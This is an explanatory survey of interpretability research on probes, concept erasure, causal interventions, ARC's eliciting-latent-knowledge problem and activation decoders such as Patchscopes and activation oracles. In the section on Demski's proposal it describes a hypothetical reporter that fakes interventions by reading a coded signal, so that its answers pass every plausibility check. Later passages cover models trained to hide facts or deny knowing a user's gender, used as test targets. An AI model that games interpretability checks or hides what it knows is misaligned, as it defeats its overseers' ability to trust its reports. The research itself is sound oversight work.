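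Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well with short rules about the board, such as one square being empty while its neighbours hold particular discs. When they switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% of cases where a different pattern made the same move legal. These figures exclude the middle of the board, where the effect was weaker. The neurons evidently do what the rules describe, but the network usually had other ways to find the move.

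The strongest doubts concern a second version of the network, which Li and colleagues trained on about 112,000 championship games. According to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), Vafa and colleagues found that this version can accept a move after one sequence of moves and reject it after another that leads to the same board. The version trained on random games doesn't have this problem. Cao and colleagues therefore argue that a probe can decode the board almost perfectly from a network that still relies on memorized patterns.

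"Nearly perfect" slightly overstates the result for the championship version, where Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong. That error rate is still much lower than any linear colour probe's on either version. Someone who saw only the probe's answers would probably conclude that the network was following the board, when its choice of moves also depended on how the game had reached that position.

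## Removing information to test whether it was used

The edits to Othello-GPT's board showed that the network uses what the probes read. Whether a reporter adds reasoning of its own is a separate matter, and experiments on it can address three different causal questions:

- Does the reporter's answer change when the predictor's activations change?
- Does the predictor's behaviour change when someone removes the information that the reporter reads?
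- Could the answer have come from the input by another route, without the predictor's computation?

A reporter may have done all the reasoning itself if its answer stays the same however the activations are changed, or if a model that sees only the input would give the same answer. These two checks catch only that extreme case. Testing whether the predictor acts on a conclusion gives more direct evidence about whether the reporter added the inference, because a predictor that acts on a conclusion must have reached it. Suppose the reporter's answer is that the guard is away. If the predictor behaves differently once researchers erase the guard's absence from its activations, it was probably relying on that fact. But the researchers must erase only this conclusion, because if they also erase the facts it follows from, the predictor's behaviour may change even though it never drew the conclusion.

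### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, studied what BERT uses when it predicts words. They removed a grammatical property from its activations and checked whether its predictions got worse. The removal takes several rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Find the directions that the classifier's weights pick out, one for each label, and set the activations' components along them to zero. The classifier can no longer tell any two words apart.
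3. Train a new classifier on what is left, because other directions may carry the same information, and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

The edited activations then go through the rest of the model, which stays as it was.

This can remove a great deal. For dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to another word, 18 rounds with 41 labels each removed 738 directions, and BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions. Any model would probably do badly after that, so Elazar and colleagues used two controls. One removes the same number of random directions. The other adds the correct labels back to the edited activations and retrains the final word-prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the damage. (They call this a test of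 selectivity, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure.)

In the table, the last three columns give BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Random directions removed | Property removed | Labels added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 12.3% | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 56.5% | 12.3% | 92.7% |
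| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 89.7% | 61.9% | 97.3% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 92.6% | 83.1% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 93.9% | 94.3% | 96.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase quite well, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered its accuracy by about 28 points more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that a probe can easily read a property that makes no difference to the predictions at that point in the model.

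The errors also looked like the result of losing grammatical information. In a version of the test where BERT couldn't see the word it had to predict, removing information about the 12 parts of speech cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences it predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "say" instead of "of".

A removal that has no effect is harder to interpret. The model may have used the property in an earlier layer, or it may be able to recover the property later. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Some information had evidently survived in a form that linear classifiers couldn't read, and later layers made it readable again.

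### Properties the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied the same gap differently, by training models on tasks where a property could not help. Their models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One version of the task used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was the same in every example, so it couldn't help a model choose an answer.

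They compared these models with others trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. For one type of network, a probe for tense reached 82.8% accuracy after the past-tense training and 82.9% after the ordinary training. Guessing would get 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects were similar, at 78.8% and 79.5%. The probes were tested on different words from those they were trained on, so they couldn't have just memorized which verbs were in the past tense.

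Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the models learned their word vectors from scratch, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 63% with either kind of training. That is still above chance, so the starting vectors explain only part of the result.

Ravichander and colleagues ran a cleaner test with an artificial task, in which a network had to decide whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. They inserted an irrelevant *c* at a random place in half the strings, and a probe could still detect it much more often than chance. Smaller networks kept less of this useless information, perhaps because they had less room for it.

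A reporter that mentions the *c* is reading information that is present in the network, so it may not have added any inference of its own. This information wouldn't count as knowledge under ARC's criteria, because it doesn't help the network do its task, but it might count as L-knowledge.

### Removing as little as possible

Repeated projection is a blunt tool. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method, least-squares concept erasure, that removes a property from the activations in a single step. It relies on a theorem that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every label. A linear classifier's average output for nouns is its output for the average noun. If nouns and verbs have the same average, it has nothing to separate them by. ("Better" here means a lower loss under any of the usual convex loss functions.)

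Of all the linear edits that make the averages equal, this one changes the activations least:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is an activation and *μ* is the average activation. *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. The method then subtracts the result from *x*. To erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's activations, it removed 17 dimensions. Repeated projection removed 360 dimensions and still left some of that information behind.

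Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiments with both methods. BERT's accuracy before removal was again 94.1%.

| Property | Repeated projection | Same number of random directions | LEACE | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
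| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With repeated projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing dependency labels or the 45 parts of speech, so those results no longer showed that BERT used either property. With LEACE, removing a property always did more damage than removing random directions, but the effects were much smaller than with repeated projection. Removing dependency labels lowered performance by 7 points instead of 85. The results still support the finding that BERT uses grammar, but the original estimates of how much look far too high.

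Larger language models seem to rely on part of speech too. In *LEACE*, erasing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's average error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the error to 3.24, worse than predicting each word from its frequency alone.

LEACE may err in the opposite direction, because it removes only what linear classifiers can use. In the earlier camera example, the predictor stores the camera's direction as −1, 0 or 1. If the camera points left and right equally often, the average stored value is 0 both when the camera is straight and when it isn't. This already meets the theorem's condition, so LEACE would change nothing, and the vault could go on using its knowledge of whether the camera is straight.

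*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a related criticism, that averages can match overall but differ within each category of a task. For example, an activation might be +1 when the guard is present by day or absent by night, and −1 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the average activation is the same with or without the guard, but anyone who knows it is daytime can tell from the activation whether the guard is present. The paper also considers erasing a property separately within each category. Another successor, SPLINCE, keeps LEACE's guarantee while preserving how the activations correlate with the labels of the main task.

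### Activations outside the normal range

Even a precise removal may leave the model in a state that no input would produce. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* with sentences like "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where BERT must choose between "locks" and "lock". They compared removing the information that "boy" is singular with changing it to plural. They used separately trained probes to measure how completely each method changed this property and how well it preserved another, whether "keys" is plural.

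In BERT's final layer, repeated projection scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for preserving the other property. A method that used the same kind of classifiers to switch singular to plural scored 1.00 and 0.72. One explanation is that "boys" can replace "boy", but no English noun is neither singular nor plural. The probes had not been trained on activations like the ones removal produces, so their low scores may partly reflect errors on unfamiliar inputs. BERT's later layers could make similar errors, which would make a drop in accuracy hard to interpret.

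Replacing one value with another can also push activations outside a model's natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three popular methods all did this. To show why it matters, they built a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A and B using three units, and chooses A if any unit is active. To change an input from B to A, a researcher adds the average difference between the two classes' activations to that input's activations.

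| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits appear to work, but the first does so only by activating unit 3, which no natural input does, so its success is not evidence of how the network normally recognises an A. Other edits may look harmless in the cases researchers test but change the model's behaviour in other cases. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training the intervention to keep edited activations close to natural ones. They acknowledge that hidden pathways may still become active, and that an unnatural activation does no harm if later layers ignore the difference.

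Recent experiments on other models also suggest that a model may make little use of information a probe can read. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into features and found that many of the features a probe weighted heavily had little effect on the model's behaviour. A smaller set influenced both the probe's output and the model's behaviour. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Linear probes could read many facts about a puzzle, but removing the probes' directions had about the same effect as removing random ones.

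In the same study, disabling one of the network's two internal states barely changed how many individual symbols it got right, but the rate of valid paths fell by 32.5%. Counting only correct symbols would have suggested that the state hardly mattered.

Interventions can fail partly because of how the probe was trained. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that linear probes trained without a penalty on their weights could read a variable accurately but failed when researchers used the probes' directions to change it. The paper recommends choosing the strength of the penalty by how well the resulting probe works in interventions. This is a modest version of a suggestion Demski made in 2022 for training reporters.

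### Demski's proposal to train reporters through interventions

Demski's entry won a prize in ARC's contest, and the Alignment Research Center described it as using the reporter to define causal interventions on the predictor. Training would repeat these steps:

1. Take a case and let a person question the reporter about it.
2. Choose a question and a different answer, such as "What if the diamond had been stolen?"
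3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
4. Rerun everything the predictor computes after the changed values.
5. Put other questions to the reporter about the new state, and have the person judge whether the answers are plausible.

For a direct translator, the smallest change might move the diamond from the pedestal to a thief's pack in minute 5. When the predictor recomputes the rest of the hour, the thief leaves with the diamond and later footage shows an empty pedestal, so the other answers fit the theft. For a human simulator, the smallest change might blank out the diamond in a few frames of the video. The diamond would be back on the pedestal in the next frame, and the simulator's answers about the rest of the hour would look odd.

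A person could also ask for a theft that leaves the video unchanged. If the reporter has no access to the request, a human simulator will answer from the video that the diamond is safe. The person knows it isn't, because they asked for the theft. The proposal is attractive because it lets people label cases that are too complicated for them to understand, which they can't do with real tampering.

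One of ARC's two counterexamples is a predictor in which each answer depends on activations scattered all over the predictor, with no fixed place for each kind of fact. It may then be impossible to change one fact cleanly. ARC expected some predictors to be like this, for the same reason that it doubted a reporter could rely on a fixed set of activations.

The other counterexample is a reporter that fakes the intervention. It checks one part of the predictor's state, which ARC called the signal. When the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human watching the video. When the signal has changed, the reporter reads the change as a coded description of the hypothetical case and simulates a human who has been told about that case. Changing the signal takes a far smaller edit than moving the diamond and everything that depends on it, so the search for the smallest change will change the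 signal, and the reporter's answers will pass every test of plausibility.

Adding random noise to the predictor's state might make this harder by scrambling the code, though a reporter could repeat the code in many places. A penalty on the number of changed activations would limit such repetition, but only if an honest edit is small. If moving the diamond properly means changing 10,000 activations, and a code repeated 1,000 times is still readable despite the noise, the fake still gets the smaller penalty. Having a second reporter answer the questions could also help, since it may not share the first one's code. That fails if reporters trained in similar ways tend to develop the same code.

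It isn't clear how likely a real reporter is to learn such an elaborate trick, but the objection to small edits doesn't depend on one. Some of the methods that Canby and colleagues tested used a probe's errors to find a small change that would flip its answer, which is close to Demski's third step. In BERT's final layer, these methods changed the intended property fairly completely, with scores of 0.73 to 0.89, but scored at most 0.40 for preserving the other property. They were the most reliable methods in the first nine layers, so the result doesn't rule out small edits. But it suggests that the smallest change that flips a reporter's answer may often not be the change a person had in mind.

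### Reasoning from the activations

Demski's proposal is meant to reject human simulators, and it would accept a reporter that does its own reasoning from the predictor's knowledge. One such reporter compares the diamond's position with the walls' to work out whether the diamond is inside, which the predictor never determined. The smallest change that flips this reporter's answer moves the diamond across a wall, and everything the predictor then computes will fit the new position. The other causal tests don't expose the comparison either. The answer changes when the positions change, removing the positions changes how the vault behaves, and the footage alone may not be enough to work out the positions if the camera has been tampered with.

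Trying to erase only the conclusion doesn't help. The positions determine whether the diamond is inside, so while they remain in the state, a reader that can compare them can recover the answer. Researchers can erase the conclusion for every possible reader only by damaging the positions too, and then they can't tell which loss changed the vault's behaviour. They can erase it for linear readers alone, but then the result depends on which computations they count as reading and which as reasoning.

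An intervention can do the reasoning itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common test of whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Researchers learn a reversible map that rearranges the network's activations into variables, swap one variable's value for its value on another input, and map the result back. The network passes if its output changes as it would under the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, there is a map that makes the network pass. They then trained nonlinear maps on language models, using the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence where one person gives it to another. The maps reached 100% accuracy on new examples even for models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

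With linear maps, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect score, which is a good reason to prefer them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a variable it uses in a nonlinear form. But restricting the test to linear maps doesn't restrict the reporter being tested. In the encrypted note example, changing one character in the predictor's state could change the whole decoded message. The reporter's answer would then depend very closely on the activations, even though the reporter did nearly all the work of reaching it.

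## The PersonaQA test of language models as decoders

A probe can answer only the question researchers trained it on. Since 2024, researchers have also used language models as reporters. Such a model, called a decoder, takes a target model's activations as part of its input and describes them, or answers questions about them, in ordinary words. It can answer almost any question, but its own knowledge of the world may be enough to answer without using the activations.

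### Putting activations into a prompt

The simplest decoders need no extra training. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, started from the fact that a language model can repeat or summarise a message in its prompt, and replaced the message with an activation:

1. Run the target model on a text and save its activation at one word in one layer.
2. Give a second copy of the model a prompt such as "[X] Please repeat the previous message", where [X] is a placeholder.
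3. At a chosen early layer, overwrite the placeholder's activation with the saved one.
4. Let the copy finish its computation and write an answer.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) generalized this method in *Patchscopes* so that the second prompt can be designed to elicit a particular fact. For example, they could save the activation at "States" in a sentence about the United States and insert it in place of *x* in "The largest city in *x*". If the copy writes "New York City", the activation was enough for it to produce the answer. But they warned that the layers after the insertion can add information, so the activation may not have contained the answer itself.

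The Patchscopes results show how much those layers can add. Patchscopes identified companies' chief executives correctly 48% of the time, compared with 5% for a linear probe. The probe could output only names that appeared in its training examples, but a language model has already learned who runs many companies.

In another experiment, they used questions such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic. They chose 46 questions where the model could answer each half separately. The model answered 20% of the full questions correctly. They then moved its activation for one half, such as "the company that created Visual Basic", into a prompt for the other half, such as "The current CEO of". For 50% of the questions, at least one choice of layers gave the right answer. This is a useful way to repair the model's reasoning, but it would be misleading as a report on the original run, because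 inserting the activation led to conclusions the model had often failed to reach.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, fine-tuned the decoder to answer questions about activations. Each training example combines some activations with a question and the right answer. The activations might come from a model instructed to talk like a pirate, and the question might be how the assistant will speak. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, this training addresses a weakness of Patchscopes, which gives a model a kind of input it was never trained on.

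In the version that later researchers tested, the decoder takes in the activations for every word of a text at its first layer, so it can use nearly all its layers to interpret them. With the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 as the decoder, this takes roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it writes, compared with about 4,096 multiplications for a linear probe that reads one of the same model's activations.

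Chen and colleagues had already tried to separate what an activation contains from what the decoder adds. If a decoder writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained only "Mount Everest". They therefore gave each word a relevancy score:

P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

Once the decoder has written "Mount Everest is a popular", the word "tourist" is likely with or without the activation, so its score is low. The score works for additions that follow from words the decoder has already written. But if someone asks which country the mountain is in and the decoder immediately answers "Nepal", that word gets a high score because it would be much less likely without the activation. This happens even if the activation held only the mountain's name and the decoder supplied the country.

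### The input-only baseline

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether people can learn anything about the target model from decoders. (This is not the Li who worked on Othello-GPT.) They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by other means such as prompting. A decoder that only recovers the target's input isn't much use, since its users already have the input.

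The researchers began with six sets of questions from earlier evaluations of Patchscopes and LatentQA. In one, the target model processes a phrase about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the decoder has to name the country's official currency. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the phrase and the question as text, with no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

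| Method | Average accuracy, Llama 3 | Average accuracy, Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text alone, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On Llama 3, the trained decoder did somewhat better than text alone on athletes' positions and sports, and worse on the countries that foods come from. The activations gave no advantage on average across the six sets. The Patchscopes figures are also unstable. When the researchers ran the same code in a different order, the Patchscopes average on Llama 3 rose from 0.38 to 0.49, still well below the baseline.

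These results don't show that the decoder ignored the target's knowledge. The target presumably also knows New Zealand's currency, and the decoder may have read it from the activations. But the decoder could equally have read "New Zealand" and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. A test that a model can pass using only the text can't distinguish the two.

The wording of the question can also influence the answer. When the researchers told the trained decoder that the currency "must be" the shekel, it agreed that New Zealand's official currency was the shekel. When they suggested the forint less confidently, it corrected them.

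### Text inversion

Li and colleagues next tested whether the activations preserve enough of the input for a decoder to answer in this indirect way. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages from a web-search dataset to reconstruct text from the target's activations, a process called text inversion. Then they gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary language model that had no access to the activations.

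Reconstructions from the activations for every word, at layer 15 of 32, were almost perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how closely two texts match. Reconstructions from the last word's activation alone scored at most 13. One of them changed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" to "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

| Activations available | Decoder | Average accuracy of decoder | Average accuracy from reconstructed text |
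|---|---|---|---|
| Every word | Trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Last word only | Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.31 |

So text inversion could account for all of the trained decoder's average accuracy and about four-fifths of Patchscopes'. The comparison favors Patchscopes because it inserts each activation at every layer of the decoder in turn and is scored correct if any of the resulting answers is right. With a single choice of layers, its average accuracy falls to about 0.10.

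Poor reconstructions may have worked so well because several of the questions ask for broad categories, such as a person's sport. A reconstruction that replaces one footballer with another would still give the right sport.

The experiment shows that recovering the text would be enough to explain the scores. It doesn't show that the decoder works this way, because two methods can have the same average score and be right on different questions. To find out what a decoder relies on, researchers need questions where reading the text and reading the target's knowledge give different answers.

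Two models know somewhat different things, so using a different model as the decoder could provide such questions. But when the researchers trained Ministral to read Llama 3's activations, its accuracy on the six sets was between 0 and 0.20, though they allowed that better training might help. In practice a decoder is usually a copy of its target and knows almost exactly the same things, so Li and colleagues had to create a difference themselves.

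### Mohammad Aziz's country

PersonaQA is a set of 72 invented people, each with a country, favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. Li and colleagues had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews about each person. They then trained the target model, but not the decoder, on these texts.

One of the 72 personas is Mohammad Aziz. In the original version he comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and follows cricket, all of which someone might guess from his name. The shuffled version mixes up the attributes, so he comes from France, eats Argentine barbecue and likes skiing. The fantasy version replaces the real names and places with made-up ones. One of its personas, Gravos Brixuna, comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

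The researchers trained a separate target on each version. Each target then read only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the decoder had to complete "The country of origin for *x*". A decoder that conveys what the target learned should answer "Pakistan" for the original version and "France" for the shuffled one. A decoder that guesses from the name should answer "Pakistan" both times.

| Version | What the target learned | Text alone | Patchscopes | Trained decoder |
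|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Aziz is from Pakistan | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | Aziz is from France | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | Brixuna is from Veloria | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last three columns give accuracy on country for everyone in the dataset. In the original version, the trained decoder was twice as accurate as the model that received only text, and with Ministral the gap was even larger, 1.00 against 0.03. These gaps are not good evidence of privileged information, because the shuffled version shows that the text-only baseline was too weak. That model often refused to answer or took too long to get to the point, while the decoder had learned to answer briefly. An input-only baseline can therefore make a decoder look better than it is, although it can also expose one that adds nothing.

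In the most revealing test, the researchers used the target that had learned the shuffled facts and scored the decoder's answers against the original ones. The decoder's accuracy on country was 0.94. For nearly everyone, it named the country that the person's name suggests, which for Aziz is Pakistan, although the target had learned that he was French. With a target that had learned the original facts, the decoder's accuracy was only 0.72, when it should have been the higher of the two if the decoder were drawing on the target's knowledge.

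Like ARC's human simulator, the decoder seems to recover what the target saw, in this case a name, and then answer from its own beliefs. Testing it only on the original version would not reveal this.

Patchscopes did get some shuffled facts right, with 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. But it scored 0.22 and 0.27 against the same shuffled lists when the target had learned the original facts instead, so those answers were probably lucky. Luck goes a long way when a method has many attempts. If each answer has a 1% chance of containing the right word, and the 32 answers are independent, the chance that at least one does is

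1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.28

Li and colleagues checked this by repeatedly asking an ordinary model the question, without giving it any activations, and counting any correct answer. The model scored 0.19 on both sports and games. On food, both it and Patchscopes scored zero.

The zeros in the fantasy version are harder to interpret. To answer "Veloria", a decoder has to produce a word it has never seen. It might fail because it doesn't use the target's knowledge, or because it can't produce the word that expresses it. The shuffled version doesn't have this problem, since every decoder has seen the word "France".

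### A decoder that knows more than its target

Li and colleagues then gave the decoder some knowledge of the fantasy world. They made a larger set of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute, and trained the target on all of them. They trained the decoder on 160 of these people and tested it on the other 40.

A second experiment reversed the difference. The target was an ordinary Llama 3 that had not been trained on the fantasy world, while the decoder had been trained on facts about its people, so a faithful decoder would have had nothing to report about them.

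| Attribute | Linear probe, target knows the facts | Trained decoder, target knows the facts | Trained decoder, target doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Music | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Li and colleagues took the scores in the middle column as a sign that a decoder may need to share its target's knowledge. They took the scores in the last column as evidence that the decoder reports its own knowledge, since a faithful decoder should have scored zero there.

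Both conclusions need some care, because the decoder had learned the short list of possible answers and could therefore get some right by guessing. Guessing among ten equally common answers gives an accuracy of 0.10, and guessing among five gives 0.20. On 40 people, a guesser with ten choices would usually score between 0.03 and 0.20. The 0.12 for country in the last column is about what guessing would produce. The 0.45 for food is much harder to explain by guessing, unless one food was very common.

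The decoder hadn't learned about the 40 people in the first experiment, so remembering their favourite foods can't explain its scores in the middle column. It must have guessed from the list or read something from the target.

In the second experiment, the decoder did far worse than would be expected if it had recovered the names and used its own memory. Before it was trained as a decoder, the model could recall 97% of the sports and 93% of the foods it had been trained on. Either it often failed to recover the strange names from the activations, or the decoder training made it forget what it had learned.

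Comparing the two experiments with each other is more informative. The trained decoder's average was 0.24 when the target knew the facts and 0.27 when it didn't, so there is no sign that the target's knowledge helped. Patchscopes shows the same pattern, with averages of 0.35 and 0.37, but its scores mean very little here because 32 independent guesses among ten answers would include the right one about 97% of the time.

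Even the answers that were only guesses are a problem. The decoder gave specific answers about people unknown to the target, and a user could not have told from those answers that they came from the decoder rather than the target.

### Whether the activations held the facts

These experiments assume that the target's activations contained the facts for a decoder to find. Li and colleagues checked that the target had learned them by giving it prompts such as "Gravos Brixuna is from". In the first fantasy set, it recalled 86% of the countries and 50% of the board games. (Strictly, this means the facts aren't privileged by their own definition, because anyone could have got them by prompting the target.)

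But this shows only that the facts are stored in the target's weights, not that they appear in its activations for a particular text. After "My name is Gravos Brixuna", the target only has to predict how the sentence continues, which may not require retrieving his country. The main tests also read only layers 1 to 15 of Llama 3's 32, so they would have missed anything the target retrieved in later layers.

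The linear probe is the most direct check, but it isn't very informative. Its average of 0.25 beats guessing among ten equally common answers, which suggests that some of the facts were readable at layer 15. The researchers trained it on only 160 people, with 4,096 numbers for each and five rounds of training, so a better probe might have found more. There was little to find on countries, since the target recalled only 20% of them in this larger set.

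Another of their experiments gives some evidence that the layer the decoder reads from matters. The target read a description of a person's tastes that ended with "Their name is", and the decoder had to give the name. The target had learned the shuffled facts, but the decoder had learned the original ones, so it couldn't work out the name itself. The decoder produced part of the right name 3% of the time at layer 20 and 14% of the time at layers 30 and 31. It never did so when neither model had learned the shuffled facts.

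So the decoder did receive a little of what the target had worked out, late in the computation, when the target was about to output the name. Li and colleagues gave this result little weight, because a copy of the same model, given an activation at the same layer, may simply finish the target's next-word prediction, and because the decoder never produced a full name. They also found that the decoder failed completely if the description didn't end with "Their name is". This fits the idea that the target retrieves a fact only when predicting the next word requires it, and predicting what follows "My name is Mohammad Aziz" doesn't require his country.

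If the activations never contained "France", the decoder couldn't have found it there, but it still shouldn't have answered "Pakistan". It should have been able to decline to answer, like the programs in Demski's definition of L-knowledge. The shuffled test is therefore good evidence that this decoder fills gaps from its own knowledge, but weaker evidence that it would ignore a fact the activations clearly contained.

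### A second attempt at PersonaQA

The closest thing to a reply is *Activation Oracles*, in which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) responded to an earlier version of the work. They trained decoders on a wider range of tasks. Because the original shuffled dataset wasn't public, they tested the decoders on their own reconstruction. The reconstruction has 100 people, and each possible answer often belongs to only three to five of them, so guessing would be right roughly 3–5% of the time.

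On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14% with the full training. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, but the extra training tasks made no clear difference there. The decoders had trained only on activations from the original models, which had never learned about these people, so scores above chance suggest that some of the information came from the target.

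Karvonen and colleagues also doubted that a much higher score was possible on the open models. The targets answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The researchers took this as a sign that the activations might not represent the facts robustly. Even so, a decoder that is right 14% or 35% of the time usually gives a wrong answer or none, and a user who doesn't already know the facts can't easily tell which answers came from the target.

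Li and colleagues suggest collecting questions that the target and the decoder answer differently when given the same text. If the decoder switches to the target's answer when given the target's activations, it is probably reading them. Models with different training cut-off dates would provide such questions without any invented people, because the newer model's training data would cover events that the older one's does not.

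## Activation oracles that answer any question

Karvonen and colleagues call their decoders activation oracles. Each is a copy of the target model, fine-tuned to answer typed questions about the target's activations. Karvonen and colleagues hoped that varied training would help an oracle answer questions very unlike those it was trained on, such as whether a model is hiding something.

Karvonen and colleagues also warn that an oracle might add its own inferences. A target model might represent several facts about a user without combining them to predict that the user is Irish. An oracle that had learned to predict users' backgrounds might combine them itself, and its answer would then reflect the oracle's understanding rather than the target's. This is the same problem as the diamond and the walls, except that nobody can list the comparisons the oracle makes.

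### How an oracle reads activations

Like the earlier decoders, an oracle receives saved activations at placeholders in its prompt. The prompt also contains a question and the number of the layer the activations came from, usually one halfway through the target. But instead of overwriting the oracle's own activation at each placeholder, researchers add the saved one to it after the oracle's second layer:

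*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

where *v* is the saved activation, *h* is the oracle's own activation, and ‖ ‖ means length. If *v* has length 50 and *h* has length 4, the oracle receives an extra vector of length 4 that points in the direction of *v*. Anything the target stores only in the length of its activations is lost. Karvonen and colleagues chose addition because overwriting *h* at this layer made the activations at the placeholders grow by a factor of 100,000 during training.

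They trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Training data | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the target follows instructions, from LatentQA | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |
| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? |
| Predicting the text before or after an activation | 600,000 | What were the previous ten tokens? |

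Predicting text needs no labels, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like. But half of those examples ask for the text before the activation, which is text inversion. About 30% of the training therefore trains the oracle in the shortcut that Li and colleagues had warned about. In an online discussion, Karvonen and colleagues explained that hiding the text makes an otherwise trivial task hard enough to be useful for training. They weren't sure how much further they could take this technique.

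As in the PersonaQA test, the training activations came only from the original model, so an oracle couldn't have memorized the secrets it was supposed to find.

### Where the right answers could come from

The tests differ a good deal in how far they rule out text inversion and the oracle's own knowledge.

| Test | Is the answer in the text? | Could the oracle supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic or language of a text | Yes | Yes, after recovering the text |
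| Facts about invented people (PersonaQA) | No | Only by guessing |
| User's gender | No | Half the time, by guessing |
| Encoded instruction | Yes, in code | Yes, if it can decode it |
| Subject of harmful fine-tuning | No | Only by guessing |
| Secret word | No | By guessing, or from clues in the activations |

For the gender test, researchers had trained each model to treat every user as a man or every user as a woman, and to deny having any information about the user's gender. The oracle was right 97% of the time, but each model assumes the same gender in every conversation, so the many prompts amount to only a few independent questions.

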